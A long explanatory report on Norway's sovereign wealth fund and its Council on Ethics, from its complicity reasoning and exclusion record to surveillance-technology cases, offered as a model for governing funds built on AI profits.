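# Ethics councils of sovereign wealth funds as templates for governing AI rents

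## Sovereign wealth funds, ethics councils and AI rents

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Governments usually finance one with oil, gas or mineral revenue, or with budget surpluses, so that temporary income can pay for public spending long after it ends. The fund buys shares, bonds and property, and the state spends some of the returns. Owning shares also makes the state a part-owner of companies and ties it to what they do. A few countries have responded by setting up an ethics council, which judges whether a company breaks basic ethical norms so badly that the fund should not invest in it.

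Norway's ethics council is the best documented. The state owns the Government Pension Fund Global (the Norwegian fund), and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. The government created the Council on Ethics by royal decree on 19 November 2004, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance notes in *The Council on Ethics*, and for two decades the council advised on which companies the fund should drop. Interim rules have suspended that role since November 2025. American proposals from 2026 would give the public either shares in AI companies or a fund built from AI profits. Whoever sets up such a fund will have to decide who judges the companies in it.

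### How Norway turned oil into shares

Norway claimed its continental shelf in 1963, and explorers found a huge oil field there in 1969. In 2023, a former governor of Norges Bank told a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that Norway had a lot of trouble handling its oil income in the 1970s and 1980s. The former governor dated the petroleum tax act to 1975, the first proposal for a fund to 1983, the fund act to 1990 and the first deposit to 1996, some 25 years after production began.

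Most of the Norwegian state's oil money comes from tax. Norwegian companies pay 22 percent tax on their profits, and oil companies then pay a special tax of 71.8 percent on what is left. Out of 100 kroner of extra profit, the state takes 22 and then 56, a combined rate of 78 percent, and the company keeps 22. *The government's revenues*, a page on the official site Norwegian Petroleum, gives two reasons for this rate: production yields "extraordinary returns", and the oil belongs to society as a whole. The state also owns part of many fields directly, paying its share of a field's costs and collecting the same share of the income. This arrangement dates from 1985 and covered 183 production licences at the end of 2024. The state also receives dividends from its 67 percent stake in the oil company Equinor.

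All of this net income goes into the fund, which Norges Bank invests only outside Norway. The foreign-only rule is meant partly to prevent Dutch disease, named after the Netherlands, where heavy spending based on the Groningen gas field drove up costs and damaged the rest of the economy. The rule also reflects the designers' fear that the fund would become a second government budget, open to every company and interest group that wanted a say in it. For the same reason, money can leave the fund only as a general transfer that covers the state budget's deficit before oil income, and no one can earmark it for a particular purpose.

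A spending rule limits the transfer, over time, to the fund's expected real return, which the government first estimated at 4 percent a year and has estimated at 3 percent since 2018. The fund is so large that transfers will cover about 27 percent of the central government's budget in 2026, the Norwegian government estimated in a white paper that March.

NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) put the fund's value at 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, or about $2.3 trillion. That makes it the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, as Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) reported. Most of that value came from investment returns. By the middle of 2026, the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner since 1996 and returns had added 15,210 billion, according to *The investments*, the half-year report of Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank's investment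 arm. The state's direct stakes in oil fields are worth 1.41 trillion kroner, roughly a fifteenth of the fund's value, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*.

Technology companies made up 32 percent of the fund's shares in the middle of 2026. Norwegians therefore already have a sizeable stake in AI profits, which they acquired without intending to and without a special levy.

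### Economic rent, in oil and in AI

Norway's heavy tax falls mostly on economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep the capital, labour and effort behind it in use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to produce, counting wages, equipment and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. If it sells for $70, the rent is $40. A state that takes 78 percent of the rent gets $31.20, and the company keeps $8.80 more than it needed, so it goes on pumping. A state that took 78 percent of the whole price would leave the company $15.40 to cover costs of $30, and the field would stay shut. Taxing rent is appealing because, in principle, a government can take a great deal of it without discouraging anyone from doing the work.

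AI rent is likewise the profit a developer earns beyond what its investors need to leave their money where it is. A developer might spend $10 billion a year on computing, electricity and staff, and its investors might need $1 billion a year. With sales of $15 billion, it makes a profit of $5 billion, of which $4 billion is rent. If a rival forces it to cut prices until sales fall to $11 billion, it still reports a profit of $1 billion but earns no rent, and a levy of half the profit would leave investors with half of what they need. Rent is harder to measure in a real company, because developers pay for research and training long before they sell anything. A profit that looks like rent this year may only be repaying earlier spending, including spending on models that failed. Norway deals with the same problem by letting oil companies deduct their investments before the special tax applies.

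There are good reasons to expect AI rents. Training a leading model requires a very large investment before the first sale, which keeps the number of serious competitors low. Advanced chips and experienced researchers are scarce. Customers who have built their software around one company's model lose time and money if they switch. A company whose models speed up its own research might also turn a short lead into a long one.

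Competition tends to reduce AI developers' rents. If several companies sell models of about the same quality, they undercut each other and prices drift down towards cost. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, push prices down further, since any firm with suitable hardware can run the same model and sell access to it. The developer of a better, closed model can then charge extra only for how much better it is than the free ones. The rest of the value goes to users through lower prices, or to whoever still owns something scarce, such as a chip design or a power station, and a levy aimed at AI developers would miss it.

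Oil rent is more secure, because nobody can copy a North Sea field, but it still varies widely. In the autumn of 2025 the Norwegian government expected 521 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026; by May 2026 the estimate had risen to 686 billion, as the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) shows. The size and duration of AI rents are much harder to predict, and anyone designing a fund around them has to rely on a guess about both.

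### Two reasons to screen companies

The reasoning behind Norway's ethical rules goes back to the Graver Committee, a government-appointed committee of 2003 named after its chair. Its report, which appeared in English as the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund* (the fund's name at the time), distinguishes the duty to avoid complicity in serious wrongs from the duty to influence the world for the better, though people often treat them as one. The committee also considered using the fund to punish companies and rejected the idea. It held that the fund should divest from a company only to avoid complicity in what the company is likely to do next, not to penalize it for past conduct.

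It is hard to say when an investor who buys existing shares on a stock exchange is complicit in a company's actions, because the company gets none of the money. The committee conceded that such an investor is unlikely to be an accomplice to anything if only consequences count, so it based its case on duty. Someone who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could have opened it alone. But the robber's children are not accomplices just because the loot pays for their upbringing, and neither is a burglar-alarm salesman who benefits from crime. The committee thought that a shareholder can be more like the person holding the door, because the investor means to profit from this particular company, the connection is lasting, and nobody forced the investor into it. It did not consider owners complicit in acts that no one could have foreseen, or in circumstances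 over which the company had no significant control.

The obvious objection to this argument is that if the fund sells, someone else buys the shares, perhaps someone with fewer scruples, and the people whom the company harms are no better off. The committee accepted this as a drawback of selling. But it counts against exclusion only if exclusion is supposed to help those people, and on the complicity view its purpose is to stop Norwegians from taking part in the harm. Evidence about share prices will not change the minds of people who accept that purpose or of those who find it self-regarding.

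Each duty calls for its own tools. Exclusion means selling a company's securities and not buying them again until the decision is revoked. It addresses the worry about complicity by ending the fund's connection to the company. The committee did not recommend exclusion as a way to change companies. It thought it unrealistic that one fund's departure could deprive a company of capital, though it accepted that bad publicity might have some effect. In 2003 the fund could own at most 3 percent of any company, and on average it owned between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the markets it invested in. The fund has grown enormously since then, so its sales are more noticeable, but other investors can still buy what it sells.

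The committee recommended that the fund influence companies through active ownership, meaning dialogue, voting and shareholder proposals. In the first half of 2026 Norges Bank voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings. It also held 2,058 meetings with companies and raised governance or sustainability at 43 percent of those meetings. Active ownership has two weaknesses. The fund still owns the company during talks, so if the talks fail it has been complicit throughout. The committee also tied active ownership to the fund's long-term financial interest, which gives the fund little basis for opposing a harmful practice that is profitable.

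When the objection was to a company's products, the committee preferred simple exclusion, because few shareholders could persuade a cigarette maker, for example, to stop making cigarettes. The choice is harder when the objection is to a company's conduct, which can change. Norway's guidelines came to include a middle course called observation, in which the fund keeps its shares but publicly places the company under watch for a set period before deciding whether to exclude it.

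Official policy has never fully separated the two duties. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*, the exclusion rules exist to keep the fund out of companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms, which is the complicity rationale. But before the suspension, the same rules also required Norges Bank to consider whether another measure might do more to reduce the risk of further violations, which is a question about influence. An older policy paper, the Norwegian government's *Ethics and exercise of ownership rights*, defends responsible investment partly because it raises awareness among investors and companies. Under the interim rules, Norges Bank cannot exclude any company on ethical grounds, so active ownership is its only remaining tool.

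Another part of the 2003 reasoning applies to any public fund. Citizens disagree about ethics, and many of the fund's owners are not yet born, so they cannot choose its manager. The committee therefore looked for norms that people accept for different reasons, and found them in international standards on human rights, labour and the environment. It declined to base the rules on Norwegian foreign policy, which it regarded as a shifting mixture of principle and self-interest.

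### Three kinds of AI fund

A government or charity that wants the public to share in AI rents could build its fund in at least three ways.

A diversified fund fed by a levy on AI profits is the closest option to Norway's model. The state taxes AI developers and invests the money in thousands of companies across every industry. If competition later eliminates the rents, the levy stops raising money but the fund keeps its existing investments. The fund can also sell its shares in any one company at little cost, including an AI developer that behaves badly, but the state would still collect the levy from that developer. By the committee's analogy, citizens might then be like the robber's children, who benefit without being accomplices. The analogy is weaker for a government that sets the levy and comes to rely on it.

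A passive stake is a shareholding in AI companies whose owner has given up or capped its votes and board seats. The public's wealth then depends on a handful of firms. Giving up the votes removes most of the means of active ownership, but it does not obviously remove complicity, since none of the committee's three reasons (the intended profit, the lasting connection and the free choice) depends on voting. Selling would end the connection, but the fund would lose the asset it exists to hold.

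A controlling stake is large enough to block or direct a company's decisions. Norway has one in Equinor, but the state holds it directly rather than through the fund, so the Council on Ethics does not cover it. The committee considered the objection that a state should not demand of foreign companies what it does not demand of its own, and replied that "a start has to be made somewhere". An owner with control can order a harmful practice to stop. If it does not, it is much closer to being an accomplice than any small shareholder is. If it sells, it hands that control to someone else.

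The Norwegian council developed around small stakes in foreign companies that the fund could always sell. What would an ethics council do in each of these three cases?

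## How Norway's Council on Ethics screened companies, 2004 to 2025

Norway's Council on Ethics investigated companies in the fund and advised on whether to drop them, using criteria it did not write. The Ministry of Finance made the final decisions for the first ten years, and Norges Bank made them after that.

The government appointed the Graver Committee on 18 October 2002 and received its report on 25 June 2003, according to the Norwegian original, *Forvaltning for fremtiden* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2003). Ministers then presented guidelines in line with the committee's proposals in the revised budget for 2004, and the Storting endorsed them. The guidelines took effect on 1 December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007), twelve days after the royal decree that created the council. On the day of the decree, IPE,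 a news service for pension investors, put the fund's value at 942.4 billion kroner, about a twenty-third of its value in September 2026.

### The criteria in 2025

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022) were the last full set of rules before the suspension. Their product-based criteria barred the fund from owning companies that make tobacco, cannabis for recreational use, or weapons that violate basic humanitarian principles in normal use. These weapons include nuclear, chemical and biological arms, cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines, and the ban also covered companies that make their key components. Once the council identified such a company, exclusion was almost automatic.

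The coal rule left more room for judgement. The fund could drop mining companies and power producers that earned at least 30 percent of their income from thermal coal, the kind burned in power stations, or based at least 30 percent of their operations on it. It could also drop any that mined more than 20 million tonnes of it a year or had more than 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. Norges Bank applied this rule without waiting for the council's advice.

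The conduct-based criteria allowed exclusion but did not require it. They applied when there was an unacceptable risk that a company was responsible for, or contributed to, any of the following:

- serious or systematic violations of human rights
- serious violations of people's rights in war or conflict
- arms sales to warring states that seriously and systematically break the rules on the conduct of hostilities
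- sales of military equipment to states whose government bonds the fund may not buy
- severe environmental damage
- unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, measured across the whole company
- serious financial crime, including gross corruption
- any other especially grave breach of basic ethical norms.

A duty to exclude every company that met one of these descriptions would have been impossible to carry out in a fund with thousands of holdings, and the state preferred to try dialogue first. The conventions behind the criteria bind states, not companies, so the council asked whether a company's own behaviour contributed to a violation and did not rule on whether a government had broken international law. It applied the same conventions whether or not the country concerned had signed them.

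New product criteria needed broad agreement among Norwegians. In 2020, a review committee rejected adding alcohol, which is legal in Norway, because it saw no national consensus like the one against tobacco. It found arguments for and against adding cannabis, which the state added in 2021. The 2021 revision also added a criterion on arms sales to warring states, extended the corruption criterion to other financial crime, and clarified that the weapons rule covered submarines and other platforms for delivering nuclear weapons.

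### When a company contributes to someone else's wrong

The hardest cases concerned harm done by someone other than the company itself, such as a supplier, a borrower or an army. The Graver Committee had been cautious about these cases. It thought a part-owner of a wrongdoer contributed to the wrong only if it controlled the business, which in practice came to mean owning at least half of it or being a partner in a joint venture. It thought a customer came close to contributing if it had a long-standing relationship with the supplier or kept buying after the abuse came to light.

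The 2020 review, chaired by Ola Mestad, who had sat on the first council, went further. *Verdier og ansvar* ("Values and responsibility"; Mestad, Andresen and colleagues, 2020) kept the high threshold for exclusion but explained how to apply it. The council should ask how serious the violation is and how closely the company is connected to it. A company is closely connected if its actions or omissions lead to, facilitate or encourage a partner's violation. When a violation is especially serious and the company could have foreseen it, a looser connection may be enough for exclusion.

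They illustrated this with a hydropower plant that causes severe environmental damage or gross human rights violations. The owner, who orders the plant, bears the main responsibility. The builder is also directly involved, and ought to have checked the likely effects on people and nature. The suppliers of cement, steel and turbines contribute to varying degrees, depending on how important their part is, how much care one can reasonably expect of them and whether they could have foreseen the harm. A bank that lends for this plant knows the plans and can attach conditions to the loan, so it is closer to the harm than a bank that lends to the owner for general purposes. It is closer still if the owner would have struggled to find the money elsewhere.

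But the committee did not want to exclude banks merely for lending to companies the fund had excluded. The fund's criteria are limits that Norway imposes on itself, and Norway cannot expect every bank to apply them to lawful business. The committee also saw limits to what exclusion could do in long supply chains. Most of the chains the council had examined had no more than two links. For child labour on West African cocoa farms or in cobalt mining in Congo, the committee pointed to active ownership and joint industry initiatives, since no single buyer could solve the problem.

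OECD and United Nations guidelines for responsible business distinguish companies that cause harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies linked to it only through a business relationship. The distinction helps settle which companies owe the victims a remedy. Mestad and colleagues warned the council against simply copying it, because the council was instead assessing which companies the fund may own. For the same reason, "contribute" in the Norwegian rules has its everyday meaning and does not imply criminal complicity.

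Exclusion is not meant as a punishment, so past misconduct counts only as evidence of future risk. In 2025 the council considered a large international bank that had paid American authorities a record fine over money laundering in 2024. A fine that large normally gives a company a strong reason to reform, but the council judged that the failings lay in the bank's culture and would take a long time to correct, so it recommended observation (Council on Ethics, *Annual Report 2025*).

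A company can defeat any such assessment by withholding information, so the 2020 committee allowed the council to count that silence against the company, but only in special situations where the risk of a gross violation was already high. The council could not use a lack of information to condemn a whole industry. In 2025 it looked at makers and heavy users of PFAS, a family of chemicals that do not break down in nature. It dropped the inquiry because it could not find out which substances each company made, or in what quantities, and so could not identify the worst producers.

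The test involves so many factors that two careful people could apply it to the same company and disagree. The council tried to stay consistent by relying on the two committees' reports and its own earlier cases. In war zones, for instance, it asked how important the company's work was to the violation, and whether the company made occasional deliveries or supplied goods specially adapted for the conflict.

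### A conduct case from start to finish

The council hired one service to monitor companies for forbidden products and another to monitor them for misconduct. If a newspaper reported that a shoe manufacturer in the fund took away its migrant workers' passports and made them pay for their own recruitment, the council would probably learn of it through the second service. The council also searched databases and received tips from organisations and individuals. Poor working conditions are often socially accepted and journalists may not report them, so the council also ran its own surveys of risky industries and regions.

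The council then decided whether to pursue the case, weighing the seriousness and scale of the abuse, the company's part in it and how likely it was to continue. Most cases ended early. Of the 261 new cases the council took up in 2025, it closed 174 the same year without passing anything to Norges Bank and recommended exclusion in eight.

If the council pursued a case, it wrote to the company with questions and had to make clear which circumstances could lead to exclusion or observation. It also told Norges Bank which companies it had selected, so that the two would not contradict each other when speaking to the same management. To investigate a shoe factory, it might pay consultants to interview workers and read documents, usually at several companies in the same industry or country so that it could compare them. In the Gulf states, security concerns prevented it from commissioning workplace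 visits, so it relied on reputable news reports and credible non-governmental organisations.

When the council was inclined to recommend exclusion or observation on conduct grounds, it sent the company a draft and invited comments. It held many meetings at this stage. In 2025 the council was in contact with 76 companies and met 24 of them. Because factories often ignored written policies, it learned to discount them and asked for action plans, whistleblower reports and evidence that managers had kept their promises. Some companies improved conditions in their factories during these talks.

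The council could recommend excluding a company or placing it under observation, but the rules did not let it propose that Norges Bank talk to the company instead. That choice belonged to the Bank. Its Executive Board made the final decision, according to OpenSanctions, which compiles the list of excluded companies. Before excluding the shoe manufacturer, the Bank had to consider whether it could reduce the risk better by using its rights as a shareholder. It could take into account the rest of the company's business, how well it was run and whether it had compensated the workers.

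When the Bank published its decision, the council published its reasoning. If the Bank chose a different measure from the one the council recommended, it had to explain why. Norges Bank Investment Management announced such decisions on 15 January, 6 February and 11 May 2025. They included exclusions, observations and "special ownership dialogue" with companies.

An exclusion had no end date, but the council reviewed each one every year. Under its published routines, new strategies or plans are not enough for a company to be readmitted. The shoe manufacturer would have to show that its factories had changed in practice. Closing the factory in the news story might not be enough either, if the company's other factories carried the same risk. For companies under observation, the council wrote a first report to the Bank within two years.

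The fund could readmit a company without a clean record. It readmitted Walmart, the American retailer, in 2019, although the company's practices still seemed to conflict with international conventions on workers' freedom to organise. Presumably, Walmart's conduct was no longer bad enough for exclusion, which takes much more than a breach of the conventions.

### Why the decision moved to Norges Bank

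Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's 2004 *Ethical Guidelines for the Norwegian Government Petroleum Fund*, the ministry made the final decisions. The Council on Ethics could work quickly under these rules. On 12 December 2004, the ministry asked it to look at the American energy company Kerr-McGee. The council sent its advice, *Recommendation on Exclusion from the Government Petroleum Fund's Investment Universe* (2005), exactly four months later, and the ministry published it in June 2005.

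Other cases took longer. On 26 May 2010 the council advised excluding PetroChina, a Chinese oil company, over serious human rights violations. More than eighteen months later, on 6 December 2011, the ministry announced that it would keep the company in the fund, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2011* (2017). On the same day it excluded FMC and Potash Corporation of Saskatchewan, and placed Alstom, a French engineering group, under observation for corruption. Foreigners could easily take the decision to keep PetroChina as a statement of Norwegian policy towards China, whatever the ministry's reasons.

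In 2014 the ministry made that argument against its own role. It told the Storting that deciding on individual companies was very demanding for a ministry, that other countries might treat its choices as the Norwegian state's opinion of a company or a country, and that the problem would get worse as the fund grew. It also complained that the tools for influencing companies were split between separate institutions. The council and the Bank got information about companies through different channels, and the ministry might not notice that a company had improved while it was considering the case, which could expose the state to lawsuits.

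The Ministry of Finance proposed putting everything under Norges Bank, including the council. The Storting accepted only part of this. A majority made up of every party except the Socialist Left Party and the Centre Party wanted to keep an independent council that would send its advice to the Bank. To tie the two together, the majority also asked the Bank to nominate the council's members. The ministry adopted its *Guidelines for observation and exclusion from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2014) on 18 December 2014, effective 1 January 2015. A new council took office under Johan H. Andresen and reported to Norges Bank, the fund's manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*.

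The transfer made it easier for ministers to say that an exclusion was not foreign policy. It also gave the decision to an institution whose main task is to earn money for the fund and whose own talks with companies were the usual alternative to exclusion.

### Who controlled the council

The guidelines called the council independent and let it open cases on its own initiative and gather whatever information it needed. It also published its recommendations in full. Mestad and colleagues considered this openness unique in the world. Publication gave the council some influence over Norges Bank, since anyone could compare the Bank's decision with the council's reasoning.

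But the council depended on the Ministry of Finance and Norges Bank for its members, budget and rules. The Bank nominated the five members, including the chair, and the ministry appointed them for four years. The ministry also set their pay and the council's budget, and the secretariat was administratively under the ministry. The Bank could set requirements for the form of the recommendations. Most importantly, a clause in the guidelines allowed the ministry to amend them, and on 7 November 2025 it used that power to suspend the council's right to recommend exclusion. The Storting supported the main rules, but the council had no legal protection of its own against changes to them.

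The people involved also came from a small circle. Six of the eight members of the 2020 committee, which interpreted the council's test, sat on the council at some point. Egil Matsen, a member in 2025, is a former deputy governor of Norges Bank, and the vice chair, Siv Helen Rygh Torstensen, was an executive at Equinor. Neither tie is a conflict of interest in itself, because Matsen had left the Bank and the fund does not invest in Norwegian companies such as Equinor. Few people in a small country understand both companies and international law and have no ties to the institutions they judge. But the council's reasons were public, which made any bias easier to spot.

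### The record

From 2015 to 2025 Norges Bank excluded 88 companies from 22 countries on the council's advice. Thirteen of those exclusions resulted from changes in the criteria, not from new conduct by the companies. The largest themes were war and labour rights. Almost a quarter of the decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation concerned ties to the conflicts in Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine, and labour cases made up nearly as large a share of the council's recommendations.

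The Bank did not always follow the council's advice. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, it placed 16 companies under observation as the council had advised, and seven more that the council had recommended excluding. It chose to talk to another ten companies that the council had recommended for exclusion or observation. The Bank therefore chose a milder measure than the council had recommended in 17 of 121 decisions, or 14 percent. The share must have been higher in conduct cases, because the Bank followed every recommendation under the product criteria until at least 2020.

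Over the same period, 20 companies had their exclusion revoked and 12 came off the observation list. Two of those 12 were then excluded, and the other ten had reduced the risk enough to satisfy the council. Observation does not explain all ten improvements, because the council tended to recommend it for companies that had already begun to reform, and some of them would have reduced the risk without it. Revocations also have mixed causes. In 2020 the fund no longer excluded any company for making antipersonnel mines, which the 2020 committee attributed to the international ban and the stigma attached to these weapons.

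The council's workload has grown much faster than its resources, as figures from the 2025 annual report show.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the fund at year-end | 8,859 | 8,659 | 7,201 |
| Companies the council assessed | 209 | 268 | 363 |
| Companies it contacted | 69 | 76 | 76 |
| Companies it issued a recommendation on | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| Companies excluded on its advice | 6 | 14 | 10 |
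| Secretariat staff | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Budget (million kroner) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

The number of companies under assessment rose by 74 percent in two years, largely because of the war in Gaza and the wider rule on financial crime, while the staff stayed at nine, leaving about 40 companies for each employee. The growth came from new cases that the council could usually close quickly, so the number of companies it contacted hardly changed.

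The 2025 budget was about 56,000 kroner for each company assessed. The fund was worth 19,601.8 billion kroner in mid-2025, according to Quartr's *Norges Bank Investment Management (NBANK) H1 2025 earnings summary*, so the council cost roughly one krone for every million kroner in the fund. The fund paid about 4 billion kroner in management fees in the first half of 2025, nearly 200 times the council's budget for the whole year.

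The council's small staff relies heavily on information gathered by others. More than half of the companies in the fund at the end of 2025 were based in Asia, but they made up only 18 percent of the value of its shares. Monitoring services concentrate on large Western companies because those interest most of their customers. A small Asian manufacturer could therefore do serious harm without the council hearing of it, while a similar American company would probably come to its attention. Many small companies in the fund may have escaped exclusion for that reason, though the number is unknown. At the end of 2025 the fund excluded 115 companies on the council's advice, and Norges Bank had excluded another 65 on its own under the coal rule.

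### What exclusions did to the fund's return

Staff account for the smaller part of the cost of screening. Excluding companies also changes the fund's return. Norges Bank estimates this effect by comparing the return on the fund's share index with what it would have been if no companies had been removed.

From 2006 to 2016, the index with exclusions returned 1.1 percentage points less in total than the unadjusted index, IPE reported. Product-based exclusions cost close to 1.9 points, and conduct-based exclusions offset part of that. With another year of data, the cost of the product-based exclusions rose to about 2.4 points, or 0.10 a year, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund's Returns*. The conduct-based exclusions had added about 0.9 points, or 0.04 a year. Portfolio Adviser gave the combined loss as 1.6 points. The Bank put the loss at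 1.3 percent in a report on its twenty years as an owner, according to Responsible Investor's *NBIM takes 1.3% hit for ethical investments, but says exclusions maintain legitimacy*.

The loss came from the rules that left the council almost no choice. Politicians had decided that the fund should not own tobacco companies or makers of nuclear weapons, and those companies' shares did well. They might plausibly go on doing well, because when enough investors refuse to hold a share, its price falls and the remaining investors get the same profits for less money. But a dozen years is a short period, and a few large companies can dominate the result.

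The gain from the conduct-based exclusions is even weaker evidence. In 2019 the fund excluded fewer than 40 companies on conduct grounds, and with so few companies, a gain of 0.04 points a year could easily be luck. It therefore doesn't show that companies that abuse workers or poison rivers make poor investments, though they might if lawsuits, fines and lost permits eventually reduced their returns. The figures do rule out a large loss from the council's own judgements, at least for those years.

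Shares made up 70.6 percent of the fund's value in the middle of 2025, or about 13.8 trillion kroner. If the exclusions still reduced returns by a net 0.06 percentage points a year, the fund would be giving up around 8 billion kroner annually, some 400 times the council's budget. This is a rough extrapolation, because the list of exclusions has changed since 2017, most obviously with the growth of the coal rule. The effect could now be larger, smaller or a gain.

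Norges Bank defended the cost of exclusions by arguing that they maintain the fund's legitimacy. The fund can keep saving for decades only if Norwegians continue to support it, and it might lose that support if it earned slightly more from tobacco and cluster bombs. An index cannot measure whether the exclusions were worth their cost.

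## How the Norwegian council judged surveillance technology and autonomous weapons

None of the Norwegian criteria mentions AI. The Council on Ethics came closest to the subject when it examined companies that sold surveillance tools to governments or helped run networks on which governments spied. In these cases a state committed the abuse, so the council had to explain how the company contributed to it.

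### Cognyte and its customers

Cognyte is an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, mostly to governments. It belonged to Verint Systems until February 2021, when Verint spun off the business with its staff, offices and customers. Cognyte says it has more than 1,000 customers in over 100 countries. At the end of 2021, the Norwegian fund owned 0.87 percent of its shares, worth 79 million kroner.

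Cognyte's software merges data from a customer's separate systems and uses machine learning, among other methods, to pick out people and connections that investigators might miss. Forbes reported that the company also sold a tool that could trace anyone to the nearest phone mast using only a phone number. Cognyte tailors its products to each customer, trains the staff who use them and provides support afterwards.

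The evidence in the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd* (2022) came from public sources and varied greatly in strength. In December 2021 Meta reported that Cognyte had created fake profiles on its platforms to deceive people and collect data on them. Meta deleted about 100 accounts, traced Cognyte's customers to nine countries, including Kenya, Mexico, Serbia and Thailand, and found journalists and politicians among the targets. In South Sudan, Amnesty International had seen documents showing that a telecom company paid Verint at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the request of the authorities. United Nations experts had written in 2016 that interception equipment from Israel made the country's security services much better at identifying people and illegally seizing them.

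The allegations about Azerbaijan and Indonesia depended largely on people who had spoken to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. One reported being asked in Azerbaijan how to discover someone's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook. Human Rights Watch had separately documented the detention and torture of gay people there. Another source said that Verint's systems had helped compile an overview of LGBT rights activists in Indonesia.

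None of this evidence linked a particular arrest to a particular Cognyte product. The council also cited torture in Bahrain, but another company had supplied the surveillance technology behind it. Most of the allegations dated from when Cognyte was part of Verint, but the council noted that Cognyte had taken over the whole surveillance business and earned about 90 percent of its revenue from existing customers. The council did not have to prove a link to individual victims, because the rules required it only to assess risk.

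The council inferred that risk from what Cognyte knew and how closely it worked with its customers. Several governments that reportedly bought its products had been publicly accused of abduction and torture, so the council concluded that Cognyte must have known this. Anyone selling such tools to these governments could foresee that the governments would use them to watch opponents and minorities. Cognyte also tailored and maintained its products and provided training, which tied it more closely to this use than a one-off sale would have.

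Cognyte replied that its products prevented crime and terrorism, that it obeyed the law and that no seller could fully rule out misuse. The council accepted that the products might prevent crime, but held that they could also enable serious abuse. It repeatedly asked how the company would avoid contributing to such abuse in future and got "only superficial answers". Cognyte also told the council that Meta had taken no action against it, although it had acknowledged in its annual report that Meta had found it in breach of the platforms' terms.

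The council recommended exclusion on 17 June 2022. It took no position on a proposal by United Nations experts to halt all sales of surveillance technology, so its finding applied only to this company. Norges Bank announced the exclusion on 15 December, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway’s Pension Fund Global Excludes 3 Firms Over Human Rights Violations*.

### Two telecom companies in Myanmar

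Two Japanese companies, the telecom operator KDDI and the conglomerate Sumitomo, were less directly connected to the abuse than Cognyte was. In 2014 their joint venture agreed to help run the network of Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), a state-owned operator. KDDI supplied technology and engineers, and Sumitomo advised on sales, marketing and expansion. In February 2021 Myanmar's army seized power and took control of MPT.

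News organisations reported that the authorities had ordered MPT to install software for listening to calls, reading messages and tracking customers in real time. An MPT official told the magazine Frontier Myanmar that the company had set up a team to monitor calls and that the system alerted the team to certain words. The official said there were arrests after MPT handed over data on people's internet use. Cognyte had won a contract in 2020 to sell MPT interception equipment, though nobody has established whether it delivered any.

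In its *Recommendation to exclude KDDI Corp* (2023), the Council on Ethics accepted that KDDI played "no direct role in the surveillance" but held that KDDI must know what MPT had installed. The council considered that a company that knows of such violations must make an effective attempt to prevent them, and must leave if it cannot. KDDI had asked MPT to follow proper procedures, with few visible results. As state employees, MPT's staff were not allowed to tell their Japanese partners what the authorities had ordered.

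KDDI's best argument was that leaving would hurt the people the council wanted to protect, because they depended on the network for health care, education and work. The council acknowledged the dilemma but gave more weight to the risk that MPT would keep handing over customer data, which KDDI had little chance of stopping while the army held power. On 29 June 2023 the council recommended excluding both companies. The fund's stake in KDDI alone was worth $788.7 million at the end of 2022.

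Norges Bank chose observation instead. It announced the decision on Sumitomo on 18 December 2023, and KDDI said its own observation period would last three years. In 2025 the companies told the Council on Ethics that they had revised their agreement with MPT to separate themselves from it organisationally and financially, and had set up regular human rights checks after talks with non-governmental organisations. The council concluded that they were working more systematically to reduce the risk, and reported this to the Bank in December 2025.

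Campaigners saw much less progress. Justice For Myanmar and six other organisations argued in *KDDI and Sumitomo must end irresponsible partnership with Myanmar junta telecom company* (2026) that MPT had been among the first operators to install a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. KDDI and Sumitomo replied that they had reduced their support for MPT and were in no position to know about surveillance on its network. The groups called this inadequate because any support helps keep the network running.

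Both accounts can be true, because the separation reduces the companies' part in the surveillance without reducing the surveillance. For a fund that wants to avoid complicity, that is an improvement, even if MPT's customers are no safer. But the council concluded in 2023 that the risk would stay unacceptable as long as the partnership lasted, and the companies still support MPT's operations.

Under the interim rules, the council can recommend lifting an observation but cannot recommend exclusion, even if the risk is still too high when the observation ends. KDDI's three-year observation ends in December 2026.

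### Cameras and hate speech

On 14 January 2020 the council recommended excluding Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance equipment, over its role in the mass surveillance of people in the Xinjiang region, according to the Council on Ethics' *Norwegian wealth fund's ethics council recommended divestment from Hikvision* (2020). The council later cited the case as a precedent against Cognyte. But Hikvision was neither excluded nor under observation at the end of 2025, according to the lists in the council's *Observation and exclusion of companies*.

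Facial recognition has played a smaller part in the council's published work. The KDDI recommendation includes reports that Myanmar's army had installed facial recognition cameras in several cities, but only as background to a case about phone networks. Similar cases in China are hard to build, partly because the council can rarely investigate there itself. Etikkrådet's *Årsmelding 2023* (2024), its annual report in Norwegian, also describes public information about Chinese companies' part in human rights abuses as increasingly scarce.

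The Council on Ethics has also considered serious violence resulting from online hate speech. It listed the subject among its human rights cases from 2015 to 2025 without naming a company or an outcome. No social media company was excluded or under observation at the end of 2025.

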